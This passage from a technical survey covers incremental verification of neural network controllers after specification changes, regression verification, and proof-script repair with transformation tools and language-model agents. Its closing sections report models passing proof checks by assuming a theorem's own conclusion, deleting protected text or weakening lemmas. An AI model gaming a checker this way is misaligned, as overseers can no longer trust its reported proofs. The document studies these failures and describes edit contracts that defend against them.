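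For a network with 7 layers, templates at layer 3 and an overhead of 0.1, the speedup is 1/(1.1 − 0.5 × 4/7), or about 1.23, if half the queries match. If a tenth match, it is about 0.96, so the templates slow verification down. The break-even match rate is 17.5 per cent. Even if every query matched, the speedup would be only 1.89, because the verifier still has to process the first three layers.

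Templates at an earlier layer could save more time, but fewer queries match there. Templates are also more useful when there are many queries, because the time spent making them is spread over all of them. If an amendment requires only one new query, making a template would take more time than it could save.

Das and colleagues explain the differences in match rates by neuron stability. A neuron is stable for a query if its possible values before the ReLU don't cross zero, so its phase is certain. If a query lies inside a template, every neuron that is unstable for the query is also unstable for the template. Suppose a layer has 200 neurons and each of 50 queries makes a different four of them unstable. Then all 200 neurons are unstable for a template that covers all 50 queries. Each unstable neuron makes the over-approximation looser, so the verifier probably can't prove the template.

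They therefore measure the share of a layer's neurons that are "jointly stable", meaning stable in at least a given fraction of the queries. Templates rarely help when this share is low, but a high share doesn't guarantee success. In some early layers of networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, most neurons were jointly stable but hardly any queries matched, because the sets of values still differed too much.

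FastCert tries out templates on 200 sample queries for each picture before the main run. It then chooses the layers and the number of templates, or uses none. The earlier practice was to always place one template at layers 2 and 3. In tests with up to 75,000 queries per picture, FastCert was faster than this in 46 of 48 configurations, with an average speedup of 1.13.

The networks behind this average differed widely. Verifying one digit classifier trained for certified robustness was 2.1 times faster with FastCert than without templates. For another classifier, trained on adversarial examples, 0.5 per cent of queries matched at the fixed layers, and verification was about 9 per cent slower than without templates. With the layers FastCert chose, 89 per cent matched and the speedup was 1.17. On CIFAR-10 networks with standard training, no queries matched under either method. Where templates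 were useless, the earlier fixed-layer method added about 10 per cent to the running time on average and FastCert added 1.6 per cent.

These results apply only to fast, incomplete verifiers and to queries about a single image at a time. An operator who needs a complete verifier for difficult cases can use templates for the first pass, but the templates don't speed up the branch-and-bound search that follows.

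### Properties that change at every moment

Some specifications change continually while the system runs. A robot that works near people, for example, may have to verify its predictions for a range of human speeds that shifts from one moment to the next. Wei and Liu (2021) studied this problem in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*. Their verifier keeps the cases from the previous time step and the set of possible outputs for each. It then uses three shortcuts:

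- If a case's new input set lies inside the old one, the old result still holds.
- If the new input set extends slightly beyond the old one, the verifier may be able to bound the effect. Suppose the network's output can change by at most 2 for each unit of input. If the old outputs lay between 2 and 10 and the input set grows by 1, the new outputs lie between 0 and 12. When the rule permits that whole range, the case needs no new computation.
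- The verifier can prove a larger input set than it currently needs, so that the next few changes stay inside it.

These shortcuts were tested on a network that predicts human movement, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer. The test widened one limit on the input slightly at each of 100 steps. Verification from scratch took 11.2 seconds per step. Keeping the cases cut this to 2.4 seconds, and adding the second shortcut cut it to 1.4 seconds. With all three shortcuts, verification took 0.95 seconds, but the share of the input region that the verifier could prove safe fell from nearly 100 per cent to 97 per cent. Larger steps reduced the savings because fewer old results still applied.

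In this test the rule about outputs stayed the same, but the stored output sets would be even more useful if it changed. As with forward reachable sets, the verifier would only have to compare each stored set with the new rule and split the cases that no longer satisfy it. It would not have to recompute any part of the network for the other cases.

More recent work reuses earlier results in complete verifiers. Elsaleh and colleagues reuse conflict clauses, while Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, start the solver from information in earlier solutions. They varied the size of the permitted disturbance, the input data and the network itself. Warm-starting significantly reduced the running time in most cases, and it let the verifier solve some queries that it could not finish from scratch within the time limit.

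## Regression verification when the policy changes along with the specification

Amendment C needs a new policy because the old one can bring the robot to rest at 2.5, and the new limit is 3. Suppose the engineers raise the braking threshold from 2.5 to 3.2. They have to prove that the changed policy satisfies the changed specification. They also want to know whether the edit has broken anything else, such as a speed limit that appears in both specifications. Edits to ordinary software often introduce errors. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that between 14.8 and 24.4 per cent of the fixes released for major operating systems were themselves incorrect.

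Regression verification means proving that a changed program or policy agrees with its predecessor or retains the predecessor's proved properties. Regression testing, the usual safeguard, compares the two versions on a fixed list of inputs, so it can miss differences on other inputs. Verifying the new version afresh covers all inputs but needs a written specification. Regression verification also covers all inputs but uses the old version as the specification. Strichman and Godlin argued for this in an early proposal, *Regression Verification*, because programmers rarely write formal specifications beyond simple assertions. The drawback is that the old version may have the same fault as the new one, as Sayedoff and Strichman (2022) acknowledge in *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls (long version)*.

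If two policies always act alike, every fact proved about the first holds for the second. But the old policy violates C, so showing that the new policy agrees with it can't prove that the new policy satisfies C. The engineers need to show that the two policies agree in the cases the amendment doesn't affect, and write a new proof for the remaining cases.

### The proof rule for programs

No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they agree, but proving that two versions of the same program agree is often easier than proving either one correct. Godlin and Strichman give three reasons in their later journal article, *Regression verification*. Nobody has to specify what the program should do, the problem splits naturally into smaller ones, and loops rarely need a special invariant because "the two versions agree so far" usually serves as one.

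Suppose a robot loses one unit of speed per step when it brakes, so that from speed n it travels n + (n − 1) + … + 1. The old controller computes this distance with a function that calls itself, and the new one contains a tidied version:

stop(n) = 0 if n ≤ 0, otherwise n + stop(n − 1)

stop′(n) = 0 if n < 1, otherwise stop′(n − 1) + n

The proof rule of Godlin and Strichman works as follows:

1. Match each function in the old version with its counterpart in the new one, and rewrite loops as functions that call themselves.
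2. Start with the functions that call no others, and work up to their callers.
3. In each pair, replace calls to functions already proved equal by the same unknown function U. The checker may assume only that U returns equal results for equal arguments. Replace the pair's calls to themselves in the same way.
4. Check that the two bodies return equal outputs for every input.

Here the last step compares n + U(n − 1) with U(n − 1) + n. These are equal for any U, and n ≤ 0 is equivalent to n < 1 for integers, so the checker can conclude that the two versions agree without computing the distance.

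The proof uses induction, so it can assume that the inner calls agree when proving that the outer ones do without being circular. A run that terminates has an innermost call, which makes no further calls, so agreement holds there first and then for each enclosing call in turn. The replacement also removes all loops and recursion, which makes the last step decidable.

The rule is sound but incomplete, and it typically fails when the two versions call themselves with different arguments. Sayedoff and Strichman give the example of two Fibonacci programs. For the input 4, one calls itself with 3 and 2 and the other with 2 and 1, so the checker can't match the call with 3. If the tool expands that call once, both programs call themselves only with 2 and 1, and the proof succeeds. Their tool looks for such expansions automatically. No expansion helps if one program adds up a list from the front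 and the other from the back, even though the totals are the same.

The rule also does not guarantee that the new controller terminates on every input. It proves only that the versions return the same output whenever both terminate. If the controller hangs while the robot is moving towards the limit, the robot is not safe, so the engineers have to prove termination separately.

An amendment adds a difficulty because it changes some results on purpose. Strichman and Godlin point out that once a function has changed, the checker can no longer replace its callers, or their callers, with a shared U without first proving their old and new versions equal. A change deep in a controller can therefore affect most of the proof.

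### Agreement outside the amended cases

For deliberate changes, *Conditional equivalence* (Kawaguchi, Lahiri and Rebelo, 2010) proposes requiring the two versions to agree only on a subset of inputs, and describes a procedure that finds such a subset automatically.

For the robot, the natural subset is the states with s > 3.2, where both policies choose the same acceleration. On the run that starts at rest at 6.5, they act identically until s reaches 3.2, at p = 4.85. The new policy then brakes and stops the robot at 3.2, while the old one would have kept accelerating before stopping it at 2.5.

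Because of this agreement, an old invariant's step condition needs rechecking only in states where the policies differ. Suppose the engineers had proved that the robot never moves left faster than 3. In states with s > 3.2, that proof still applies. In the remaining states, the new policy accelerates to the right at the full rate, which can only reduce a leftward speed, so the speed limit still holds. Amendment C follows from the original argument about stopping points with 3.2 in place of 2.5, provided the robot starts with s ≥ 3.2.

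Facts about whole runs are harder to keep. Once a run reaches the threshold, the two robots are in different places and may behave differently even after s rises above 3.2 again. If one of the robot's jobs was to collect parcels at 2.8, the new robot can't do it.

Charalambous and colleagues instead require the new version to agree with the old one wherever the old one already satisfied a chosen property. If that property is amendment C, the new threshold fails the test. For example, a trip on which the old policy stopped the robot at 3.1 complied with C, but the new policy would stop the robot at 3.2. The difference comes from the extra margin of 0.2, which the engineers chose and the amendment did not require. The engineers may well accept this difference, but it is useful to have it reported.

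A checker can also show that a change doesn't affect another part of the program by comparing only the outputs that part uses. In an example from Charalambous and colleagues, a fix corrects a function that should shrink a box by a fixed margin but fails to shrink its height. One caller reads only the width. A contract for the old function requires it to reduce the width by 2 but doesn't constrain the height. The tool first proves that the old function meets the contract, then that every width the contract allows equals the new function's width. Together, the two proofs show that the fix can't affect that caller.

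A language model writes the contracts, and the verifier rejects any that the old function doesn't meet. On 272 pairs of C programs, the regression checker never declared a pair equivalent when it wasn't, and it exposed nine pairs that the benchmark had wrongly labelled equivalent. In a separate test on 51 programs averaging about 20 lines, the three language models produced usable contracts for 36 to 40 of them.

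### Why a small weight update touches everything

These methods work because an edit usually leaves most of a program unchanged. But fine-tuning a neural network typically changes weights in many layers, so there may be no unchanged part to match.

The two-neuron speed controller from the previous section illustrates this. Suppose an update changes the weight 2 to 2.1 in both neurons:

a = max(0, 2.1x − y − 5)

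b = max(0, 2.1y − x − 5)

z = a + b

At x = 4 and y = 0, the speed z rises from 3 to 3.4. The speed changes for every input that activates a neuron, so the old and new networks agree only where both output zero. But the new network still keeps the speed below 5, as the rule requires, so a useful comparison has to allow small differences. ReluDiff, a tool discussed in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, bounds how far apart the outputs of two networks can be. If the old speed is at most 3 and the new speed differs from it by at most 0.5, the new speed is at most 3.5.

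### Starting from the old search tree

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) presents IVAN, a tool that instead checks the property again but reuses the case splits from the old branch-and-bound search. For the speed controller, a search from scratch computes limits five times, while IVAN starts with the old search's three final cases. With the new weights, z is at most 3.4 if only one neuron is active, and the two neurons still can't be active together, so IVAN closes all three cases after computing limits three times.

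The same cases would work if an amendment lowered the speed limit to 4 at the same time, since 3.4 is below 4. But the published experiments changed only the network, so they don't show how much time the tree saves when the specification changes too.

IVAN also scores each split by how much it tightened the bounds in the old proof. It removes splits that achieved little and favours the effective ones if it has to split again. In the paper's four-neuron example, a search from scratch takes nine computations, reusing the whole tree takes five, and reusing the pruned tree takes three.

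The main tests used networks whose weights were rounded to 16 or 8 bits, a common way to make networks faster. IVAN was on average 2.4 times faster than a search from scratch on image classifiers and 3.8 times faster on aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Most of the benefit came from hard queries, including one whose solving time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. Coarser rounding reduced the speedup. On one digit classifier, IVAN was 4.4 times faster with 16-bit weights but only 2 times faster with 8-bit weights.

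A further test changed every weight at random. With changes of 2 per cent, IVAN was 1.3 to 2 times faster than a search from scratch on the five image classifiers. With changes of 10 per cent, it was slower on four of them, because the old splits no longer suited the new network. According to the paper, even the 2 per cent changes are larger overall than those from typical rounding or fine-tuning. But rounding is meant to preserve what the policy does, while fine-tuning for an amended rule has to change it, so the savings after an amendment could be smaller than in the main tests.

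IVAN checks the old cases without regard to which are most likely to contain a violation. Olive, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues presented in *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* in 2025, puts those first. It uses two facts about each case in the old tree:

- **The computed margin.** A smaller margin means that the old network came closer to violating the rule there.
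- **The depth in the tree.** A deeper case has more neurons with a fixed phase, so the limits are more precise and an apparent violation is less likely to be a false alarm.

One variant of Olive always follows this order. The other also tries less suspicious cases, because the update may have made the old tree misleading.

Zhang and colleagues tested Olive on 1,445 queries about 15 networks, made from five image classifiers by rounding weights or removing some of them. Olive was clearly faster than IVAN on queries where the network violated the property, and about as fast where the network satisfied it. This is expected because a verifier can stop at the first violation but must check every case to complete a proof. Olive may therefore be most useful while engineers are still adjusting a policy to a stricter rule, when many candidates are likely to fail.

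### Conditions under which the old proof transfers

Sometimes a short calculation can show that an update is too small to matter. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* proves such a condition for updates that change only the last layer. In the original speed controller, that layer adds a and b with weights of 1 each. The highest speed is 3, which is 2 below the limit of 5, and the length of the vector (a, b) never exceeds 3. If the change in the two weights has length δ, the speed changes by at most 3δ, so the old tree still proves the rule for any δ below 2/3. For example, changing the weights to 1.4 and 0.6 gives δ ≈ 0.57, and the speed stays at or below 4.2.

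Cheng and Yan, in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, develop conditions for fine-tuned networks and for networks that have to handle new inputs. Each requires a formal analysis of only a small part of the network. They build on three kinds of stored information:

- **State abstractions** are sets that contain all the values a layer can produce. If fine-tuning changes only the early layers, and their new outputs still lie inside the stored set, the rest of the old proof applies unchanged.
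- **Network abstractions** are simpler descriptions that cover everything the network may do. If the fine-tuned network still fits the description, it inherits whatever follows from that description. The "bridge" that Zhou and Tripakis place between a neural controller and its environment can serve the same purpose.
- **Lipschitz constants** limit how much an output can change for each unit of change in the input. If fine-tuning shifts the values at some layer by at most 0.1, and the unchanged later layers can magnify a shift at most fivefold, the output moves by at most 0.5.

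Conditions like these are sufficient but not necessary. A new network that fails one may still be safe, but checking this takes more verification. Cheng and Yan tried their approach on a one-tenth-scale vehicle whose network uses a camera image to choose a point to steer towards.

### Repairing a policy without losing verified start states

The methods so far check a new policy after somebody has produced it. Producing one is difficult because a network uses the same weights in every situation, so training it to handle one can make it worse at another. The local barrier repair of Lv and colleagues avoids this by changing the policy only inside a box. *Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2025) allows the whole policy to change but requires it to stay safe from every start region that a verifier has already approved.

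Their method, ISAR, divides the possible start states into regions and verifies each one. It then works through the failed regions, making random changes to the weights and scoring each result by

average margin in the failed region + λ × average of log(margin) in the protected regions

The margin measures how far a run is from violating the specification, and is negative if the run violates it. The logarithm falls steeply as a margin approaches zero, so a change that brings a protected region close to failure gets a very low score. The constant λ sets how much weight protection gets in the score. ISAR sometimes accepts a worse score, especially early in the search, to avoid getting stuck.

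The score uses only sampled start states, so it can't guarantee that a protected region stays safe. The guarantee comes from running the verifier again on the repaired policy. In the tests, ISAR kept every verified region and repaired 81.4 per cent of the failed regions for an underwater vehicle and 23.5 per cent for a simulated car that has to climb a hill. None of the reinforcement learning, imitation learning and shielding methods that Lu and colleagues compared it with kept all the verified regions. Lu and colleagues count a region as repaired if the sampled runs succeed, which is a weaker criterion than the one for protected regions.

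After an amendment, the operator must first re-verify the old policy under the new rule, because only regions that pass are worth protecting. The protection also covers only what the specification constrains, so from a protected start the repaired policy may follow a different route or take twice as long, provided it still satisfies the rule. A conditional equivalence check would detect such a change, but fine-tuned networks rarely pass it.

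### What full retraining loses

If engineers retrain the policy from new random weights, a neuron has no particular relation to the one that held its position before. If the architecture is the same, the old search tree still divides the inputs correctly, but engineers have little reason to expect its splits to be useful. If the architecture is different, the tree doesn't apply. Stored conflicts, proof templates and output limits depend on the old weights, so none can be reused without a new proof.

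Forward reachable sets can't be reused either, because they describe where the old policy could take the system. An old invariant or barrier certificate is still worth trying, since only its step condition depends on the policy. For the robot, reusing it requires proving that the new network brakes fully whenever s falls to 3.2.

Results that never depended on the policy remain fully valid. These include entailments between specifications, backward reachable sets, shields, and the environment's half of a proof split by a bridge. Engineers who expect to retrain often therefore have good reason to base as much of the safety argument as possible on these results. Even then, the verifier may return "unknown" for a retrained network that is safe.

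## Repairing proof scripts by transforming them

Automatic verifiers can't prove everything a safety argument needs. For the train's shield and the Cedar tools, experts used a proof assistant (also called an interactive theorem prover), in which a person develops a proof and the computer checks it.

The user writes definitions, a theorem statement and a proof script. The script is a list of commands called tactics, such as "use induction on n" or "simplify". After each tactic, the prover shows what remains to be proved. In Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq, a finished script produces a proof term, which spells out every step of the argument. A small program called the kernel then checks the term. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020) surveys provers built this way. If the kernel is correct, neither a bug in a tactic nor a script from an unreliable source can get a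 false theorem accepted.

The kernel doesn't check that a theorem's statement means what people intended. *CAPRI* (2026) describes a "repair" that added the desired conclusion to the theorem's assumptions. The prover Isabelle correctly accepted it because the new theorem was trivially true. Changing a definition can also change a theorem's meaning without changing its text. *ProofPatch* (2026) gives the example of a function that moves a number into a given interval. When the function's definition changes, the tool marks every theorem about it for another human review, but keeps the existing approval of an unrelated inequality.

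### How a change breaks a script

Suppose a robot's speed is a whole number and its controller has two commands. "Brake" lowers the speed by 1 unless it is already 0, and "hold" leaves it unchanged. The theorem says that a speed of at most 3 is still at most 3 after either command. The script has three steps:

1. Consider each command separately.
2. For "brake", use the lemma that lowering a number by 1 never makes it larger.
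3. For "hold", use the assumption that the speed was at most 3.

If engineers fit stronger brakes that lower the speed by 2, the definition changes and step 2 fails, because its lemma is about lowering the speed by 1. The theorem is still true, and replacing the lemma with a similar one repairs the script.

If they instead add a command "creep", which sets the speed to 1, step 1 produces three cases and the script covers only two. The old steps still work, but somebody has to prove the new case.

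An amendment might also strengthen the statement by requiring the robot to stay to the right of position 2. The old steps still prove the speed limit, but they contain nothing about positions. Proving the new requirement takes the idea of a stopping point, and rearranging the script won't produce that idea.

Scripts can also break just because a name changes. Woos, Wilcox and colleagues give an example in *Planning for Change in a Formal Verification of the Raft Consensus Protocol*. Coq automatically names a theorem's assumptions, and the script refers to one of them as H0. After somebody adds another assumption, Coq names the original one H1 instead, and the script fails.

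### Which repairs a machine can finish

Replaying a proof after names have changed requires little more than a list of old and new names. Mathlib, a mathematical library for Lean with 1.9 million lines, changes constantly. Baanen, Ballard and colleagues (2025) report in *Growing Mathlib* that the vast majority of the resulting adjustments are very simple, such as renamed theorems, renamed files and small changes of syntax. When the maintainers rename a theorem, they keep the old name working for several months, with a warning that gives the new one.

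Transporting a proof means adapting it to a different but equivalent representation of the same things. This can also be mechanical, because the old proof already contains every idea the new one needs.

If a specification change makes a statement stronger, the new statement may be false, and no algorithm can decide for every statement whether a proof exists. A tool can search for the argument that the old proof lacks, but it can't guarantee that it will find one.

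### Pumpkin Pi, step by step

Pumpkin Pi is a tool for transporting proofs in Coq, which Ringer, Porter and colleagues (2021), in *Proof Repair across Type Equivalences*, built for changes to datatypes. A datatype definition lists the ways to build a value. A list, for example, is either empty or an element placed in front of another list. Merely swapping the order of these two cases in the definition breaks a standard proof about reversing lists. Editing the script directly is awkward even here. It has six lines, which can be arranged in 720 orders, and some of the lines also need internal changes. Pumpkin Pi therefore works on the more regular proof term, in three steps:

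1. **Configure.** The engineer or the tool describes an equivalence between the old type and the new one, meaning a pair of conversions that undo each other. The description matches each way of building or reasoning about old values with a counterpart for new ones.
2. **Transform.** The tool replaces every old component in the proof term with its counterpart.
3. **Decompile.** The tool turns the new term back into a script that people can read and maintain.

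A classic test is the change from unary to binary numbers. A unary number is either zero or the successor of another unary number, so 3 is the successor of the successor of the successor of zero. This representation suits proofs by induction, but writing a million takes a million symbols. A binary number is either zero or a positive number built from 1 by appending the digits 0 and 1.

The binary definition has no successor, so the engineer supplies a function that adds 1 to a binary number. The engineer also supplies an induction rule of the old shape: if a property holds for zero, and holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n, it holds for every binary number. For unary numbers, Coq can confirm that (n + 1) + m equals (n + m) + 1 just by applying the definition of addition, but for binary numbers this takes a lemma, which the transformation has to insert wherever the old proof relied on that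 computation.

For example, we can prove n + 0 = n for unary numbers by induction. It holds for zero, and if it holds for n, then (n + 1) + 0 = (n + 0) + 1 = n + 1. The transformed proof follows the same steps with the binary components and does not refer to unary numbers, so the engineer can delete the old type. A simpler method would convert each binary number to unary and apply the old theorem. That is sound, but the new library would still depend on the old definition.

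The transformed addition is slow because it still counts up one step at a time. Ringer and colleagues therefore proved that it agrees with Coq's fast binary addition and transferred the theorems to the fast version. They also had to mark where the old proofs relied on computation, because the tool couldn't find those places.

Coq checks every transformed term, so a bug in Pumpkin Pi can't make Coq accept an invalid proof. The proof script that Pumpkin Pi suggests may not work without editing, but the engineer can use the transformed term instead.

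### What the case studies found

Ringer and colleagues report eight case studies:

| Change | Effect on working time |
|---|---|
| Lists become lists that carry their length | Hours for proofs that had been too hard to write by hand |
| Lists become lists of one particular length | Hours, after days of struggling by hand |
| Unnamed tuples become named records | Returns after an initial investment in learning the tool |
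| Two cases of a small language swap places | No difference, because the old scripts still worked |
| The same language gains a new case | No saving |
| Two cases become one case with a true-or-false label | Minutes saved |
| Two assumptions swap places | No saving, because of manual annotation |
| Unary numbers become binary | About the same as repair by hand |

Most of these are the developers' own estimates from small examples. The third is stronger evidence because it comes from an engineer at Galois who was verifying an implementation of TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. After the developers added caching, the engineer found the tool fast enough for a code base with tens of thousands of lines.

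The fifth case is the closest to an amendment that adds something. Ringer and colleagues treated the new language as equivalent to the old one plus a separate type for the additions. The tool could then transport the old functions and leave the obligations for the new case to the engineer. But the repaired functions ran inefficiently and were useful mainly for testing handwritten versions.

### When several values mean the same thing

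Some changes of representation have no exact equivalence. A program can store a queue as one list, which makes removing the oldest item slow. A faster design uses two lists, one for new items and one, in reverse order, for items to be removed next. A queue with two items then has three representations instead of one, depending on how many items have moved to the second list.

*Proof Repair across Quotient Type Equivalences* (Viola, Fan and Ringer, 2025) extends Pumpkin Pi to such cases. The natural tool is a quotient type, which treats all representations of the same thing as equal. Rocq has no quotient types, so the paper uses setoids, which are types paired with a relation that states which values count as equal. Each function then needs an extra proof that equal inputs give equal outputs. Without it, replacing one representation with another inside a proof would be unsound.

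For the queue, the tool generated these proofs for the operations that add and remove items, but Viola and colleagues had to write them for two helper functions. The tool then automatically repaired the main theorem about the two operations. The repaired removal function didn't benefit from the faster design, so they wrote a fast version, as they had for addition, and proved that it agreed with the repaired one. The method also worked for integers represented as differences, where (5, 2) and (6, 3) both mean 3, and for polynomials stored without their zero terms.

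### Re-expressing a rule and strengthening it

Transport is useful when an amendment rewrites a safety specification without changing what it requires. Suppose the robot's operator changes the units from metres to millimetres, so that p > 2 becomes p > 2,000. If positions are real numbers, each value in metres matches exactly one in millimetres, and the old proofs can be transferred. If the software stores positions as whole numbers, the match fails, because 2,500 millimetres has no counterpart in whole metres and the old theorem doesn't cover it.

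*Proof Repair and (Co)algebra Equivalences* (Plante, Paul and colleagues, 2026) identifies exactly which changes this kind of tool can handle. The old and new types must be generated by the same pattern of building operations. Unary and binary numbers qualify because zero and "add 1" generate each of them. The engineer's choice of operations fully determines the repair, because only one translation between the types respects them. The paper also proves that the method doesn't need univalence, a principle that treats equivalent types as equal and that earlier work relied on, so similar tools could be built for Lean, the language of the Cedar proofs. It extends the theory to infinite data such as streams, which no existing repair tool supports.

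No such tool can handle Amendment C. A transported theorem has the same meaning as the original in different terms, so transporting p > 2 can only show again that the robot respects a limit of 2. Transport can still help with the rest of the proof if an amendment adds a requirement to existing data. Suppose a sensor log may have any length, and a new rule requires exactly ten readings. The residual obligation is to prove that every log has ten readings. Once an engineer has proved this, Pumpkin Pi can move the existing theorems about logs to the new type.

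### Writing proofs that survive change

How much an amendment breaks also depends on how the proof is organised. If the robot's engineers stated s ≥ 2.5 as a separate lemma, the proof of amendment B only has to cite it and add a line of arithmetic. If they proved it only inside the script for p > 2, someone has to extract that argument first.

Large statements may also need disproportionately long proofs. The 2020 survey by Ringer and colleagues cites a study of the verified operating-system kernel seL4 in which proof length grew with the square of the statement's size. If that held for every theorem, splitting one statement into two independent halves would halve the total proof length. But the finding is a correlation, and the parts of a real specification often depend on each other.

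Automation can replace steps that depend on details. In the speed example, a script that applies arithmetic to every command would still work with both the stronger brakes and the new "creep" command. But heavy automation can produce proof terms that take long to check and failures that are hard to debug. Mixing automated and detailed steps is also risky, because a general simplification tactic may give a different result after the library gains a new rule, and a precise step that follows it may then fail. Mathlib has a program that warns authors about this combination.

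Woos and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on design. They verified an implementation of Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of a service consistent across several computers. The implementation has 530 lines of code and the proof has about 50,000. While they were developing their first proof, each change of plan meant updating nearly every line of it. They then adopted several rules:

- **Hide definitions behind lemmas.** Other proofs may use only stated facts about a function, such as "the timeout handler never changes the log". They survive any rewrite of the function that keeps those facts true.
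- **Find assumptions by their form.** A tactic that searches for a suitable equation continues to work when H0 becomes H1.
- **Keep statements and proofs in separate files.** Editing one proof then doesn't force Coq to recheck the proofs that rely on its theorem. This made rechecking after an edit more than 100 times faster. A final check of the whole development is still necessary, because two theorems might each assume the other.
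- **Prove shared arguments once.** Many of the invariants followed the same pattern of induction, so they turned the pattern into a reusable theorem.

A later change tested the last rule. To answer clients sooner, Woos and colleagues swapped the order of two function calls in the program. Updating the shared theorem took about three hours and restored all 85 or so invariants about the system's internal state. Another five invariants, about the messages that clients see, relied on a method that depended on the order of the calls. Repairing these individually also took about three hours in total. The average was therefore roughly 2 minutes per invariant with the shared theorem and 36 without it. Woos and colleagues call this example close to a best case, since the change suited their design and they wanted to make it partly because they expected the proofs to be easy to update.

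## Repairing proof scripts with language models

Transforming an old proof can't supply an argument that the proof lacks, such as the new case for the command "creep". Language models can now write many of these arguments.

Language models usually repair proof scripts in a loop. The model edits the script, the prover checks it and reports errors, and the model tries again until the prover accepts the script or the attempts run out. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) describes Aria, a simple version of this loop built around Claude Code, a general programming agent, with Claude Opus 4.7. After a failed attempt, Aria returns the line where the proof broke, the error message and the goal remaining at that point. It also stops any tactic that runs for more than 300 seconds, because some tactics search forever and never produce an error. The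 agent chooses its own strategy and gets up to 30 retries per lemma.

An error message alone often gives the model too little information to repair a proof. For example, a message that a rewriting step found nothing to rewrite doesn't show whether the equation was wrong or was used in the wrong direction. *RAIN* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a specialised agent of the same name that therefore also gives the model the goal and assumptions at the point of failure. The agent temporarily skips broken branches so that it can collect errors from later branches in the same check. Removing these two features lowered its success rate per attempt from 90.9 to 86.8 per cent and raised the cost by about a third.

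The kernel rejects every invalid proof, so a failed attempt wastes only time and money. But a model that can edit the whole file can also pass the check by changing the theorem into one that is easier to prove.

### Success rates when the statement is fixed

Most published results concern proof generation, not repair. Researchers delete a working proof, keep the statement and ask the model for a new proof. These results are still relevant when a specification changes, because an operator can discard a broken script and ask for a new proof of the amended statement.

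Aria produced the strongest result, proving all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a Coq library for reasoning about programs whose threads share memory. It needed no human help, used about 380 hours of model time, and proved 79 per cent of the lemmas at the first attempt. It also proved all 318 theorems in a library about regular languages, of which earlier language-model provers had proved about one in eight.

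Models may have seen public proofs like these during training, but memorisation can't explain most of their success. To check for it, Kan and colleagues also gave Aria 72 lemmas that nobody had yet proved in Lean, although related Coq proofs existed, and Aria proved them all. Zhou and colleagues tested RAIN on a project newer than the model it used, and 93.3 per cent of attempts succeeded.

Smaller models do less well, especially on long proofs. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on proofs about the operating-system kernel seL4. The model proposes one step at a time, other tools discard proof states that have counterexamples, and Isabelle's automatic prover Sledgehammer runs if the search fails. The system proved 77.6 per cent of the test theorems, compared with 40.3 per cent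 for Sledgehammer alone, but only about 20 per cent of those whose human proofs had more than ten lines. The theorems it proved account for 36.2 per cent of the human-written proof lines.

*Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoReal, which uses a model of similar size to write a whole proof without feedback from Isabelle. AutoReal proved 51.7 per cent of 660 theorems from parts of seL4 that the project designates as important. The two systems were tested on different theorems, so the percentages don't show which is better.

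The evidence is less encouraging for amendments that break many proofs at once. *VerusWeave* (Ribeiro, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on concurrent programs in Verus, an extension of Rust in which developers write specifications and proofs next to the code. Although the paper calls the tasks repairs, the code and specifications stay the same and the agent only refills proof code that the researchers deleted. Four agents using GPT-5.6 Luna solved 56 to 64 of 75 tasks with isolated gaps, but completed only 5 to 8 of 17 modules when the same kinds of gaps appeared together throughout a module. Part of the difference may come from the time limit, which was 20 minutes for both a single gap and a whole module.

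Stronger models have come out since these tests, so current success rates are probably higher.

### Edit contracts

Kan and colleagues point out that an agent can pass the prover's check by dropping or weakening the lemma it was supposed to prove, so Aria checks for this separately. RAIN compares the theorem's statement before and after, and looks for new axioms and for commands that skip a proof. These checks would still miss a changed definition.

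*CAPRI*, from August 2026, offers a stricter method based on an edit contract. This is a file that names the region the model may edit, the theorem that has to remain, the commands it must not use and the Isabelle setup for the final check. A repair counts only if it passes two independent tests:

Accept = Build ∧ Conforms

"Build" means Isabelle accepts the edited files. "Conforms" means everything outside the permitted region is byte-for-byte identical to the original and the edit meets the contract's other conditions. The checker rejects even harmless reformatting outside the region, so nobody has to judge which changes are harmless.

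The experiment tested GPT-5.6 Sol on twelve failed proofs from four Isabelle developments, one of them about social, legal and ethical rules for autonomous agents. It ran each of five workflows three times on every proof, for 36 runs per workflow and 180 in total.

| Model may edit | Attempts | Error message in first request | Valid repairs | Accepted by Isabelle with forbidden edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
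| Whole file | 1 | No | 22 | 0 |
| Whole file | 1 | Yes | 24 | 0 |
| Whole file | Up to 4 | Yes | 31 | 3 |
| Whole file | Up to 4 | No | 32 | 3 |
| Proof only | Up to 4 | Yes | 29 | 0 |

Of the 180 runs, 138 ended in a valid repair. Another 31 followed the contract but never produced a proof that Isabelle accepted, and five ended with unusable output or with forbidden edits that Isabelle also rejected. In the remaining six, Isabelle accepted files in which the model had changed protected text. One was the "repair" that assumed its own conclusion, and in the other five the model had deleted protected text around the proof.

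All six came from workflows that combined whole-file editing with repeated attempts, where they made up 6 of the 69 results that Isabelle accepted. The results for individual theorems imply that at least four concerned the one theorem that no workflow repaired. The numbers are small, but they are consistent with the idea that a dishonest edit is more likely to be the first one Isabelle accepts when a model can't find an honest proof and keeps getting new attempts.

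Restricting the model to the proof body prevented forbidden edits but reduced the number of valid repairs from 31 to 29. The two lost repairs were for the same theorem. The restricted model also saw less of the file, so missing information, rather than the editing restriction, may explain the loss. In a later trial, the same interface with two worked examples produced 33 valid repairs, although that trial also used a different provider. These results strongly support proof-only editing as the default. If a repair needs a new helper lemma or a changed definition, a developer can expand the permitted edits to include it.

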